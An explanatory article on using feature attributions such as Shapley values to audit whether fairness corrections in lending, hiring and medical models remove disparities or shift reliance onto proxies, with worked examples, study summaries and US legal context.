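# Using feature attributions to audit fairness corrections in machine learning models

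## Fairness corrections, proxies and feature attributions

Lenders, hospitals and courts use machine learning models to score people, for example on how likely they are to repay a loan or reoffend. The models learn from past records, and their decisions often differ between racial groups or between the sexes. A fairness correction is any change to the data, the training or the decision rule that is meant to reduce such a disparity. Researchers also call it a fairness intervention or bias mitigation. A feature attribution is a number that describes how much one input, such as income, contributed to a model's output.

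Suppose a lender's model approves far fewer applicants from one racial group than from another. The lender corrects the model, which then passes the lender's fairness test. The corrected model may have stopped using whatever produced the disparity, or it may now use other inputs that carry much the same information. The test result can be the same either way. An attribution audit tries to distinguish the two cases by comparing the feature attributions of the baseline model (the one before the correction) and the corrected model, input by input.

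### What a fairness test measures

Race is a protected attribute here, a characteristic on which decisions should not wrongly depend. Most fairness tests compare rates between the groups defined by such an attribute. The table below gives invented counts for 200 applicants. We assume the lender knows who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
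| of these, approved | 48 | 24 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| of these, approved | 8 | 6 |
| Approved in total | 56 | 30 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions. Here it is 56% minus 30%, or 26 percentage points. Some authors use the difference in mean score instead. The equalized odds gap accounts for the true outcome. Among people who would repay, the model approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, so the true positive rates differ by 20 points. Among people who would default, it approves 20% and 10%, so the false positive rates differ by 10 points. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences, 20 points.

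Closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. If the lender matched group A's approval rates of 80% for repayers and 20% for defaulters, it would approve 32 repayers and 12 defaulters from group B, or 44 people compared with 56 from group A. The equalized odds gap would be zero, but the demographic parity gap would still be 12 points because more people in group A would repay. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, argue for this reason that demographic parity rarely suits medicine or criminal justice, where outcome rates differ between groups. Their argument depends on the recorded outcomes being correct, because if past discrimination shaped the records, equal error rates will reproduce it.

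Both gaps depend only on counts of decisions and outcomes, which contain no information about inputs. The gaps can even shrink because a model has stopped working, since a model that flags almost nobody has nearly equal error rates in every group. Anderson and Visweswaran trained four kinds of model to predict urinary tract infection in feverish children, then corrected each for equalized odds between Black and non-Black patients. The gaps fell from between 0.29 and 0.54 to between 0.03 and 0.16, but the neural network's recall, the share of infected children it flagged, fell from 0.53 to 0.01.

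### Where a correction acts

A correction to the data changes what the model learns from. The standard example is reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders describe in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012) as a way to remove discrimination from a dataset without changing any labels. Each record gets a weight that depends on its group $g$ and its outcome $y$:

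$$W(g,y)=\frac{P_{\text{expected}}(g,y)}{P_{\text{observed}}(g,y)}$$

The expected probability is what the probability would be if group and outcome were independent. If the lender's training data have the proportions in the table, half the applicants belong to group B and half would repay, so under independence 25% of records would be group B repayers. The observed share is 20%, so each of those records gets a weight of 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. Group A repayers get 0.25/0.30, about 0.83. After weighting, each of the four combinations counts as 50 people, and group membership no longer predicts repayment, though it can still be associated with every other input.

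Other corrections act during training. With a fairness constraint, the algorithm searches for the most accurate model whose gap stays below a set limit. Anderson and Visweswaran used one such method, exponentiated gradient reduction. Another correction adds an adversary, a second model trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output, and penalizes the first model when those predictions are correct. Neither method requires the developer to name the inputs that should lose influence. The optimizer determines which inputs do, and this is a large part of why the result needs an audit.

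The last place to apply a fairness correction is the decision rule. A lender can leave the scoring model unchanged and set a different approval threshold for each group, such as 620 for group A and 600 for group B. The score's attributions then cannot change, so an auditor has to attribute the final approval decision, with group membership among the inputs.

### Proxies

Deleting race from a model's inputs tends to fail as a remedy because of proxies. A proxy is an input, or a set of inputs, that carries information about the protected attribute and can stand in for it. Postcode is the usual example of a proxy for race. Suppose a segregated town has an eastern and a western postcode, and 80 of the 100 applicants in group B live in the eastern one, compared with 20 of the 100 in group A. Guessing "group B" for every eastern address and "group A" for every western one would be right 80% of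 the time. A model that penalizes the eastern postcode therefore penalizes mostly group B, even though race is not an input.

Proxies can also be harder to spot. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that inputs can together reveal information that none reveals alone, as a person's browsing history can reveal gender. Fair-lending analysts deliberately use such links. For example, the *STRATA* model (2025) infers race from name and geography. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested the interest rates proposed by five language models and found that large discrepancies persisted when the prompt gave the name of the applicant's university instead of race.

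Neutralizing the obvious proxies can leave much of a disparity. In one test, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) used Adult, a benchmark in which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Correcting every decision that the audit flagged raised the ratio between the sexes' rates of positive decisions from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the common "four-fifths" threshold of 0.80. The remaining disparity came through education and hours worked, which the method had classed as merit.

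It isn't obvious that those two inputs should be removed. Hours worked carry information about sex, but they also plausibly help to predict earnings. An input associated with the protected attribute can serve as a proxy for it. Whether it is wrong to use such an input is a judgment about the decision at hand, which feature attributions can't settle.

A related legal distinction is between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Disparate impact means applying a rule that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms one group without an adequate justification.

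In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), under which that act no longer supports disparate-impact claims. Neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as proxies with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging a protected group. The CFPB commentary also bars credit scoring systems from using any protected characteristic except age as a variable, which makes thresholds that differ by race or sex hard to defend. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts development corporations sued to stop the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center,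 which represents them.

### The Shapley value

To find out whether postcode matters more or less after a correction, an auditor needs a measure of how much it matters in each model. The most common one is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, give it in this form for a set $N$ of $n$ inputs:

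$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ have this person's values and the other inputs take values from randomly drawn members of the population. The bracketed term is the change in that average when we add input $i$ to $S$. The fraction weights each set $S$ so that the sum equals the average change over all orders in which we could add the inputs.

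With two inputs the sum is short enough to do by hand. Let a model estimate the probability of repayment from income (high or low) and postcode (east or west). Its output is 0.9 for high earners in the west, 0.5 for high earners in the east and 0.3 for all low earners. Half the applicants earn a high income, half live in the east, and the two inputs are independent. Now take a high earner from the east:

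- With nothing known, the average output is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.5.
- With only income known, it is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7.
- With only postcode known, it is (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4.
- With both known, it is 0.5.

There are two possible orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

$$\phi(\text{income})=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.7-0.5)+(0.5-0.4)\bigr]=0.15$$

$$\phi(\text{postcode})=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.4-0.5)+(0.5-0.7)\bigr]=-0.15$$

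Shapley values always sum to the applicant's output minus the average output. Here that difference is zero, so the two attributions sum to zero. The applicant's score looks ordinary, but the eastern address has cancelled everything that the high income contributed.

The number of sets doubles with each added input. Seven inputs give 128 sets, and the 210 inputs in one of the medical datasets that Anderson and Visweswaran used give more than $10^{63}$. Auditors therefore use software, most often the package SHAP, that computes or estimates the values with shortcuts. The variants differ in how they fill in the unknown inputs.

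Linear models need no such machinery. Let the output be $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$, with independent inputs. Revealing input $i$ replaces its average contribution, $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i]$, with its actual one, $w_i x_i$. The change is the same whichever inputs are already known, so averaging over orders leaves it as it was:

$$\phi(i)=w_i\,\bigl(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]\bigr)$$

In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley attribution is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. For example, a credit score might add 2 points per thousand dollars of income and subtract 30 points for an eastern address. Mean income is $50,000 and half the applicants live in the east. An eastern applicant who earns $60,000 gets 2 × 10 = +20 points from income and −30 × (1 − 0.5) = −15 points from address, so the applicant's score is 5 points above average. When inputs are correlated, learning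 one also changes what to expect of the others, and variants of the Shapley value give different attributions.

### One person and a whole population

All the figures so far are local attributions: they explain one applicant's score. For a picture of the whole model, auditors usually take the absolute value of an input's attribution for each person and average over the population. The result is a global attribution. In the linear credit score every eastern applicant has a postcode attribution of −15 and every western applicant one of +15, so the global attribution of postcode is 15. (Without the absolute values, the average would be zero.)

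Taking absolute values discards the direction of an effect, which is often what a fairness audit is meant to check. Suppose a correction turned the 30-point penalty for eastern addresses into a 30-point bonus. The global attribution of postcode would be 15 both before and after, although the model would now favor the people it used to mark down. Averaging the signed values within each group would reveal the change. Given the town's residential pattern, group B's average postcode attribution would go from −9 to +9.

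An auditor who looks only at the attribution of the protected attribute can also wrongly conclude that a correction solved the problem. Begley and colleagues retrained a model on the Adult data with a penalty on the influence of sex. The attribution of sex dropped to zero, correctly, because the output no longer depended on that input. But the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of test cases, and the demographic parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attributions of marital status and relationship had increased instead.

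### The steps of an audit

An audit has to cover all the inputs and rule out changes that would have appeared without any correction. The order of the steps matters because almost any pattern of changes can seem reasonable to someone who has already seen it.

1. State the expected change. Before computing anything, the auditor writes down which attributions should move and in which direction. For the lender, postcode might shrink toward zero while income stays about where it was.
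2. Compute the attributions for the baseline model and the corrected model, using the same applicants, the same reference population and the same kind of output. Otherwise a difference in method can pass for a difference between models.
3. Divide the change. The auditor works out how much of the reduction in the gap belongs to each input, including any inputs that pushed the other way.
4. Test the change against noise. Training the same model again with another random seed or sample also shifts its attributions, and this variation is called retraining noise. If postcode moves as much between two copies of the baseline as it did between baseline and corrected model, the comparison gives no evidence of an effect.
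5. Confirm it by other means. One check is to change the suspected proxy while holding the other inputs fixed and see how far the output moves, which measures the model's reliance on that input directly. Another is to test how well the input predicts group membership in the lender's own data.

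## How a correction can shift reliance onto proxies

When Begley and colleagues penalized the influence of sex on an income model, marital status and relationship gained influence. Such a substitution can happen without anyone intending it, because training minimizes prediction error. If past decisions depended on group membership, any input that helps to predict the group also helps to predict the decisions. Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs can cause this shift, and so can requiring equal results across groups from a model that does not receive the attribute.

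### Dropping the protected attribute

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give an example in which loan officers charge some people more because of their race. The officers set the interest rate as

$$\text{rate}=b-x_1-z$$

Here $b$ is a base rate, $x_1$ is the applicant's relative salary, and $z$ is race, coded as +1 for White applicants and −1 for everyone else. The two groups are the same size, and rates are in percentage points. The officers ignore another variable, $x_2$, which describes the postcode and is higher in wealthier neighborhoods. Salary and postcode each have mean 0 and variance 1. Salary is unrelated to race or postcode, but postcode has a correlation of $r$ with race.

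The lender now trains a linear model on the officers' past decisions but leaves out race, because the law forbids its use. For a model of the form $b-a_1x_1-a_2x_2$, the mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[((a_1-1)x_1+a_2x_2-z)^2\bigr]=(a_1-1)^2+a_2^2-2ra_2+1$$

This is smallest when $a_1=1$ and $a_2=r$, so the lender ends up with

$$\text{rate}=b-x_1-r\,x_2$$

Salary's weight does not change. Postcode now influences the model, although it had no influence on the officers, and its influence is stronger when it predicts race better. Grabowicz and colleagues call such a change induced discrimination.

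Suppose $r$ is 0.6. The officers charged White applicants $b-1$ on average and the others $b+1$, a gap of 2 points. The average postcode value is 0.6 for White applicants and −0.6 for the others, so the postcode term lowers the average rate for White applicants by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 points and raises it for the others by the same amount. The gap is now 0.72 points, all of it due to the postcode term.

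The correction is a large improvement on average, and a fairness test would record it as one. But it also shifts the surcharge from some people to others. A White applicant from a poor postcode ($x_2=-1$) used to get a discount of 1 point and now pays 0.6 points extra. A non-White applicant from a wealthy postcode ($x_2=+1$) used to pay 1 point extra and now gets a discount of 0.6 points. Non-White applicants in poor postcodes still pay extra, now 0.6 points, although the lender can truthfully tell them that race is not an input.

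The remaining gap grows as the model gets more inputs that help predict race. In general, the gap is $2R^2$ points, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $z$ that the inputs jointly explain in a linear regression. Adding another proxy that correlates 0.6 with race and is independent of postcode within each group raises $R^2$ from 0.36 to 0.53, and the gap from 0.72 to 1.06 points. With enough such inputs, the model would restore nearly the whole original disparity. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that surnames and occupations can also serve as proxies.

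All this depends on tainted training data. If the officers had charged $b-x_1$, deleting race would have changed nothing and postcode would have a weight of zero. To avoid these effects, a lender could fit the model with race included and then replace everyone's $z$ with its average, which is zero. That gives $b-x_1$, with no gap and no weight on postcode. Grabowicz and colleagues base their correction on a version of this idea.

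*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) removed race, ethnicity and gender from models that score job applicants, and the models' predictions got worse. When race was an input, attending a top school raised Asian applicants' scores the least. Without race, the models could no longer weight top schools differently for each group, so attending one counted for relatively more among Asian applicants.

### Demanding parity from a group-blind model

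A developer can add a parity constraint to reduce the remaining gap. The training algorithm then uses the protected attribute to measure the gap, but the finished model does not take the attribute as an input. This appears to equalize results without treating anyone differently.

Suppose an employer scores job applicants. Only merit, $x_1$, is relevant, and the employer can measure it perfectly. Another input, $x_2$, is irrelevant, such as time spent on a sport that mostly men play. Let $z$ be +1 for men and −1 for women, with equal numbers of each. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. Merit has a correlation of 0.5 with $z$, the sport has a correlation of 0.8 with $z$, and the two inputs are independent within each sex. The baseline model scores people by $x_1$ alone, so men average 0.5 and women −0.5, which gives a demographic parity gap of 1 in mean score.

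The employer now wants the linear score $s=a\,x_1+c\,x_2$ that stays as close as possible to merit while giving both sexes the same mean. The sport averages 0.8 for men and −0.8 for women, so equal means require

$$0.5a+0.8c=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c=-0.625a$$

Because both inputs are associated with sex, they also have a covariance with each other, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The mean squared error is therefore

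$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1-s)^2\bigr]=(1-a)^2+c^2-0.8(1-a)c$$

Substituting for $c$ turns this into $1-1.5a+0.890625a^2$, which is smallest at $a=1.5/1.78125=0.842$. The corrected score is

$$s=0.842\,x_1-0.526\,x_2$$

The corrected hiring model penalizes a sport because the sport helps predict an applicant's sex. The best linear guess of sex from these two inputs is $\hat z=0.214x_1+0.714x_2$, and the corrected score equals $x_1-0.737\hat z$, which is merit minus a deduction that grows with how male the application looks.

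On average, the correction does what the employer wanted, raising women's scores by 0.5 and lowering men's by 0.5. But an individual applicant of either sex gains only if $0.158x_1+0.526x_2$ is negative. The table compares four applicants. Its last column shows $x_1-0.5z$, the score the employer could use if it were allowed to take sex into account. This score removes the difference between the group means directly.

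| Applicant | Merit $x_1$ (baseline score) | Sport $x_2$ | Group-blind correction | Correction using sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| Woman B | 0 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Man C | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Man D | 0 | −1 | 0.53 | −0.5 |

Woman A loses most of her score because she plays the sport, and Woman B overtakes her despite having less merit. Man D gains as much as Woman B because the model has no input that distinguishes them. If the inputs follow normal distributions within each sex, this correction, which is meant to help women, lowers the scores of about 7% of women and raises those of about 7% of men. In 13% of randomly drawn pairs of women, the one with less merit gets the higher score. The correction that uses sex never reverses the order of two women, and its scores are closer to merit, with a mean squared error of 0.25 compared with 0.37.

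Divol and Gaucher (2024) proved in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* that even a more sophisticated group-blind model can't avoid this. If the best unconstrained predictions differ between groups, and the inputs never determine anyone's group with certainty, then no group-blind score can both satisfy demographic parity and preserve everyone's order within their group.

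Suppose a score satisfied parity and also preserved the order of merit, and consider a woman at its 70th percentile. Parity puts her score at the 70th percentile among women, and because the score preserves order, her merit is at that percentile too. A man could have exactly the same inputs, and by the same reasoning, that level of merit is also the 70th percentile among men. If this holds at every percentile, men and women already had the same distribution of merit, so no correction was needed.

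Divol and Gaucher also showed, for two groups and under mild conditions, what the most accurate group-blind score with parity depends on. It needs only the best prediction of the outcome and a quantity proportional to

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{P(\text{group 1}\mid x)}{p_1}-\frac{P(\text{group 2}\mid x)}{p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the groups' shares of the population. $\Delta$ is positive for people whose inputs are more typical of group 1, so it is an estimate of group membership. In the hiring example $\hat z$ plays this part. Divol and Gaucher conclude that the optimal score indirectly implements disparate treatment.

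A correction that allows a small gap still requires the inference. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) derives the best group-blind predictions under approximate parity, and these also depend on $\Delta$. Under one of the paper's two penalties, each person's prediction moves part of the way toward that of a matched counterpart whose inputs are typical of the other group, and it moves more when the person's inputs point more strongly to one group.

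They also tried the obvious shortcut of guessing everyone's group with a classifier and then applying the correction designed for known groups. On synthetic data, the groups' predictions still differed. On data from 1,994 US communities, where the task was to predict violent crime, the shortcut gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than an existing group-blind method. The hiring example suggests why. Subtracting $0.5\hat z$ from merit instead of $0.5z$ would leave a gap of 0.32, because the guess is less extreme than the truth. A group-blind model has to give its guess a larger weight, 0.737, to reach parity.

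### Group thresholds and their group-blind imitations

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, had already conjectured that group-blind corrections work this way. They studied what they called disparate learning processes, which use the protected attribute in training but not at prediction time, and compared them with openly setting a separate threshold for each group.

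Setting a separate threshold for each group closes a gap between them with the least loss of accuracy. Let $p$ be the probability that an applicant is qualified, given all inputs including the group. Without a parity constraint, the most accurate rule approves everyone with $p$ above 0.5. Reversing one of its decisions lowers expected accuracy by $|2p-1|$, which is 0.04 for an applicant with $p=0.48$ and 0.40 for one with $p=0.30$. Accuracy therefore falls least if the rule approves people in the disadvantaged group who fell just short, rejects people in the other group who barely passed, and works outward from there, which amounts to one threshold per group.

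Lipton and colleagues proved that such thresholds are the most accurate rule when the groups' approval rates must be equal, or when the difference or ratio between them is limited. A group-blind rule with the same approval rates is less accurate unless it makes the same decisions. They assumed that the true probabilities are known. A real lender has only estimates, so it may not get the full gain in accuracy if its samples are small or unrepresentative.

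A group-blind model's response to a fairness correction depends on how fully its inputs encode the group. If they encode it fully, there is some function $g$ with $z=g(x)$, and any rule $f(x,z)$ can be written as $f(x,g(x))$. A sufficiently flexible model can then apply group-specific thresholds without receiving $z$. Lipton and colleagues think such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses $z$ directly. If the inputs encode the group only in part, the model favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group, as in the hiring example. Developers also have an incentive to add inputs that predict the protected attribute but are irrelevant to the outcome, because these improve the constrained model's performance.

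Lipton and colleagues illustrated partial encoding with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on experience, and applicants with about 10 years had an even chance of being hired. Men averaged 11 years and women 5. The data also included hair length, which had no bearing on hiring, but women tended to have longer hair. Lipton and colleagues then applied a published fairness constraint that limits the correlation between the protected attribute and the model's output. The model hired men and women at nearly equal rates, but it now favored long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men who would not have qualified on experience alone.

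A hiring model that uses hair length is an exaggerated example, so Lipton and colleagues turned to data on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's program in computer science at a large US university. The program had admitted men and women at almost the same rate. To create a bias, they relabeled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected, then trained models on half the data and tested them on the rest. The other inputs revealed little about gender. A model that predicted gender from inputs such as country of origin and interests scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

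Even so, the constraint had the same side effect. It was meant to help women, but 5 of the 43 applicants it changed from admitted to rejected were women, all of whom had other characteristics that the model associated with men. The study can't establish how common such harm is, because five women are few and the bias was artificial, but it does show that the harm can occur without a strong proxy.

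The constraint also did little for parity, raising women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to at most 77.6%. Using separate thresholds for each group raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to close to 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive decisions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100 means parity.

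| Dataset | Protected attribute | Unconstrained model | Group-blind constraint | Group thresholds, same accuracy as the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | Gender | 31 | 29 | 52.9 |
| Marketing | Marital status | 82 | 102 | 100.3 |
| Credit default | Gender | 88 | 85 | 100.0 |
| Employee attrition | Marital status | 65 | 69 | 100.4 |
| Customer attrition | Marital status | 49 | 84 | 100.2 |

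On two of the five datasets, the constraint slightly widened the disparity, and on the credit data it also cut accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74. These results are partly due to the particular method used, which only approximates the parity condition. The theorem limits how well any group-blind method can do, but it doesn't show how close a better method could come to that limit.

### Neural networks that infer the group

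An auditor can look for postcode and hair length because they are columns in a table. But a neural network can build a proxy internally from inputs that mean little on their own, such as the pixels of a photograph. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, looked for such proxies in networks that classify pictures of celebrities, for instance as smiling or not. They used nine labels, giving 72 pairs of a target and a protected attribute. For each pair, they trained networks with twelve strengths of a parity penalty. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the last layer, the set of numbers from which the network computes its output.

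Networks that treated the groups more equally in their results separated them more sharply internally. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty went with more accurate recovery of the protected attribute, and the association was statistically significant in 62. In one case, where the target was the label "attractive", the accuracy of recovering gender rose by more than 8 percentage points to 98%.

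A network can of course contain information that does not affect its decisions. To find out whether this information did, Lohaus and colleagues trained an uncorrected network with two outputs: $f$, a score for the target, and $g$, a guess at the protected attribute. They then searched for weights with which

$$f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2$$

would reproduce the decisions of a penalized network. On the attractiveness task it did so about as well as another penalized network trained from a different random seed. The formula has the same structure as the corrected hiring score, merit minus a multiple of guessed sex.

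Because the guess had its own term, they could test what would happen if a person appeared to belong to the other group. They replaced each person's $g$ with the other group's median and counted how many decisions changed. Up to 30% changed for the most strongly corrected attractiveness model, compared with roughly 7% when they only retrained with a new seed. Up to 35% changed for a correction that relabels borderline training examples instead of penalizing the network. On the smiling task, where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 to 10 percentage points, the replacement changed few decisions.

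This is good but indirect evidence that some corrected networks act on inferred gender. Lohaus and colleagues made the replacement in the reconstruction, which only imperfectly approximates the penalized network. Because retraining a network changes some of its predictions anyway, they accept that they cannot say gender decided any particular person's case. They also did not expect the result to hold for methods that train the internal representation to hide the group.

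A later test supports a more qualified version of their finding. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, tried to recover the protected attribute from the numbers that each of nine kinds of model feeds into its final classification step. On the Adult data, a linear classifier recovered it from the uncorrected network 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 80.0% after adversarial debiasing and 75.9% after FairMixup, which augments the training data. Most of the other corrections stayed within about 2 points of the uncorrected network, so the effect isn't general. The adversary in adversarial debiasing checks only the model's output, which is probably why it doesn't limit what the earlier layers encode.

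Shkabrii and colleagues propose FairSplit, which keeps group information in a separate part of the internal representation and classifies from the rest. On the Adult dataset, this lowered a linear classifier's accuracy in recovering the group attribute to 60.5%, but a nonlinear classifier recovered it from all nine models with 78.5% to 80.6% accuracy. On the photographs that Lohaus and colleagues also used, with attractiveness as the target, FairSplit cut the demographic parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points. Yet gender could still be recovered from the part used for classification 88.2% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the uncorrected network.

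### The case for using group membership openly

If a group-blind correction works by guessing who belongs to which group, an organization may do better to use the actual group openly. Lipton and colleagues give several reasons besides accuracy for doing this with group-specific thresholds. Thresholds preserve the order within each group, and the organization can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses. Policymakers can debate a threshold, but few could say how changing a penalty's strength would affect anyone. Thresholds also leave the underlying probability estimates alone, while a constraint applied during training distorts them and makes it unclear what the scores mean.

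The open approach has a drawback that the group-blind one hides. In the hiring table, the correction that uses sex gives Man C, with a merit of 1, the same score as Woman B, with a merit of 0. Whether that is defensible depends on why the sexes differ in measured merit. If $x_1$ accurately predicts job performance, the employer is giving up some performance for parity. If $x_1$ partly reflects opportunities that women were denied, then $x_1-0.5z$ may be the more accurate measure of ability. We can't tell which explanation is right from the data alone. Lipton and colleagues also acknowledge that some people will see group thresholds as discrimination in their own right.

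The same issue arises in criminal justice, where the stakes are higher. COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly rates Black defendants as medium or high risk about twice as often as white defendants. *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* (Purves and Davis, 2023) discusses two ways to use race openly: setting different risk thresholds for each racial group, or estimating each group's risk on a separate "track." It examines the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's view that separate thresholds are disparate treatment but separate tracks are not. The distinction would matter to a developer because thresholds change the consequence of a given score, while tracks change how the algorithm calculates it.

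US law makes it difficult to use race or sex openly in a model. The CFPB commentary rules out both as variables in credit scoring systems, and a 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. Lohaus and colleagues argue that the networks they studied are also likely to be unlawful in many settings, because they behave in the same systematic way as a model that infers each person's group and applies a different cutoff to each group. They call for legal reform to permit fairness corrections explicitly, and note that EU law is more permissive.

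Kim, a legal scholar, disputes the premise that every use of race needs special justification. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), she argues that courts should first ask whether a given strategy discriminates at all, since not all race-conscious efforts to reduce bias trigger legal scrutiny. In her view, treating them all as discrimination wrongly implies that the algorithm was neutral before anyone considered race. Her argument seems right for the loan example, where the lender needs race in the training data to keep race from influencing the rates. It's less clear that the argument would justify group thresholds.

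The federal government has meanwhile weakened the pressure to reduce disparities. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks et al., 2026) describes an executive order in which President Trump condemned disparate impact and directed agencies to move away from liability for it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) finds no clear legal test for when a decision-maker may use a variable that stands in for race. Fagan proposes choosing the tool whose inputs have the weakest total proxy power, but finds the choice harder when two algorithms produce similar but not identical results.

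## Deciding in advance which attributions should move

The corrected hiring score penalizes a sport that the baseline ignored, changing its weight from zero to −0.526. An employer who wanted equal average scores could call the correction a success, while a rejected woman who plays the sport could call it a new form of discrimination. They agree about the change in weight but disagree about which inputs should be allowed to affect the decision. Auditors therefore need to decide which inputs are allowed before anyone computes the attributions.

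Writing the answer down first may also help if the model is challenged in court. Courts consider what developers knew and intended, so Grabowicz and colleagues think a court may acquit developers whose reasoning was legally sound, even if their model was flawed. A dated record of which inputs the lender accepted, and why, would be evidence of that reasoning.

### Sorting the inputs

An auditor can sort inputs into three classes. Protected inputs, such as race, must not influence the decision. Suspect inputs are associated with a protected attribute, and there is no accepted reason for them to influence the decision. Legitimate inputs may influence the decision even if they differ between groups.

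In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas Carulla and colleagues (2017) describe two ways to separate permitted inputs from suspect ones. The auditor can list the permitted inputs and treat everything else the protected attribute affects as suspect, or list the likely proxies, such as names and languages spoken at home, and permit the rest. Kilbertus and colleagues note that permitting only a few inputs can be too restrictive when a protected attribute has complex effects.

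A statistical test can help identify suspect inputs. Fagan imagines a bank whose model predicts default from two inputs: whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint bank accounts they hold. Each supplies half of the model's predictive power. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it accounts for all of the predictive power and the other two inputs no longer contribute, because they had only been indicating who was divorced. The same test works on the loan model that omits race. Adding race reduces postcode's weight from 0.6 to zero, while salary's weight stays at 1. Real inputs will often lose only part of their weight, so someone has to decide how large a drop makes an input suspect.

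Testing inputs one at a time can miss combinations that reveal a protected attribute. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) found that German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, contained no woman who was both single and borrowing to buy a car. A model could therefore approve a man for reasons that included both facts and did not include gender but could apply only to men. The auditor should list such a pair as suspect even if each input is acceptable alone.

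Lawmakers specify which attributes are protected but not which inputs are legitimate. Courts assess the legitimacy of inputs case by case. Grabowicz and colleagues give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were admitted less often than men but had applied to departments with lower admission rates. The overall process was judged legal, so a model of those admissions could use choice of department, even though gender influenced that choice.

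Developers should not do the sorting alone, because they have a reason to call every predictive input legitimate. According to Fagan, judging whether a goal is reasonable is a moral decision that needs little technical skill, while finding out whether a less discriminatory model could reach the same goal is a technical problem. He would leave the search for alternatives mainly to plaintiffs, provided they can get data to test.

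### Business necessity

If an input disadvantages one group, US employment law lets the employer defend it by showing business necessity. This defense comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Black employees challenged the company's use of a high school diploma requirement and a general intelligence test. Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Supreme Court that the law prohibits a practice that excludes Black workers and cannot be shown to relate to job performance, whatever the employer intended. Duke Power had adopted both requirements without seriously studying whether they predicted performance, according to the opinion as excerpted in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. The later statutory wording, which Waxman, Lee and colleagues quote in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business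 necessity."

Credit regulation had a similar test for almost fifty years. A lender could keep a neutral practice with unequal effects if it served a "legitimate business need" and no practice with less unequal effects would serve that need just as well. The official commentary's example was a minimum income requirement for an overdraft. The requirement might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it was probably acceptable if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness.

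An auditor can apply this test by asking two questions about each suspect input. Does it predict something the organization legitimately cares about? If so, would another input predict the same thing with less effect on the disparity? The sport in the hiring example fails the first question. Postcode might predict repayment because some areas are losing jobs, but then the lender could use local job losses directly.

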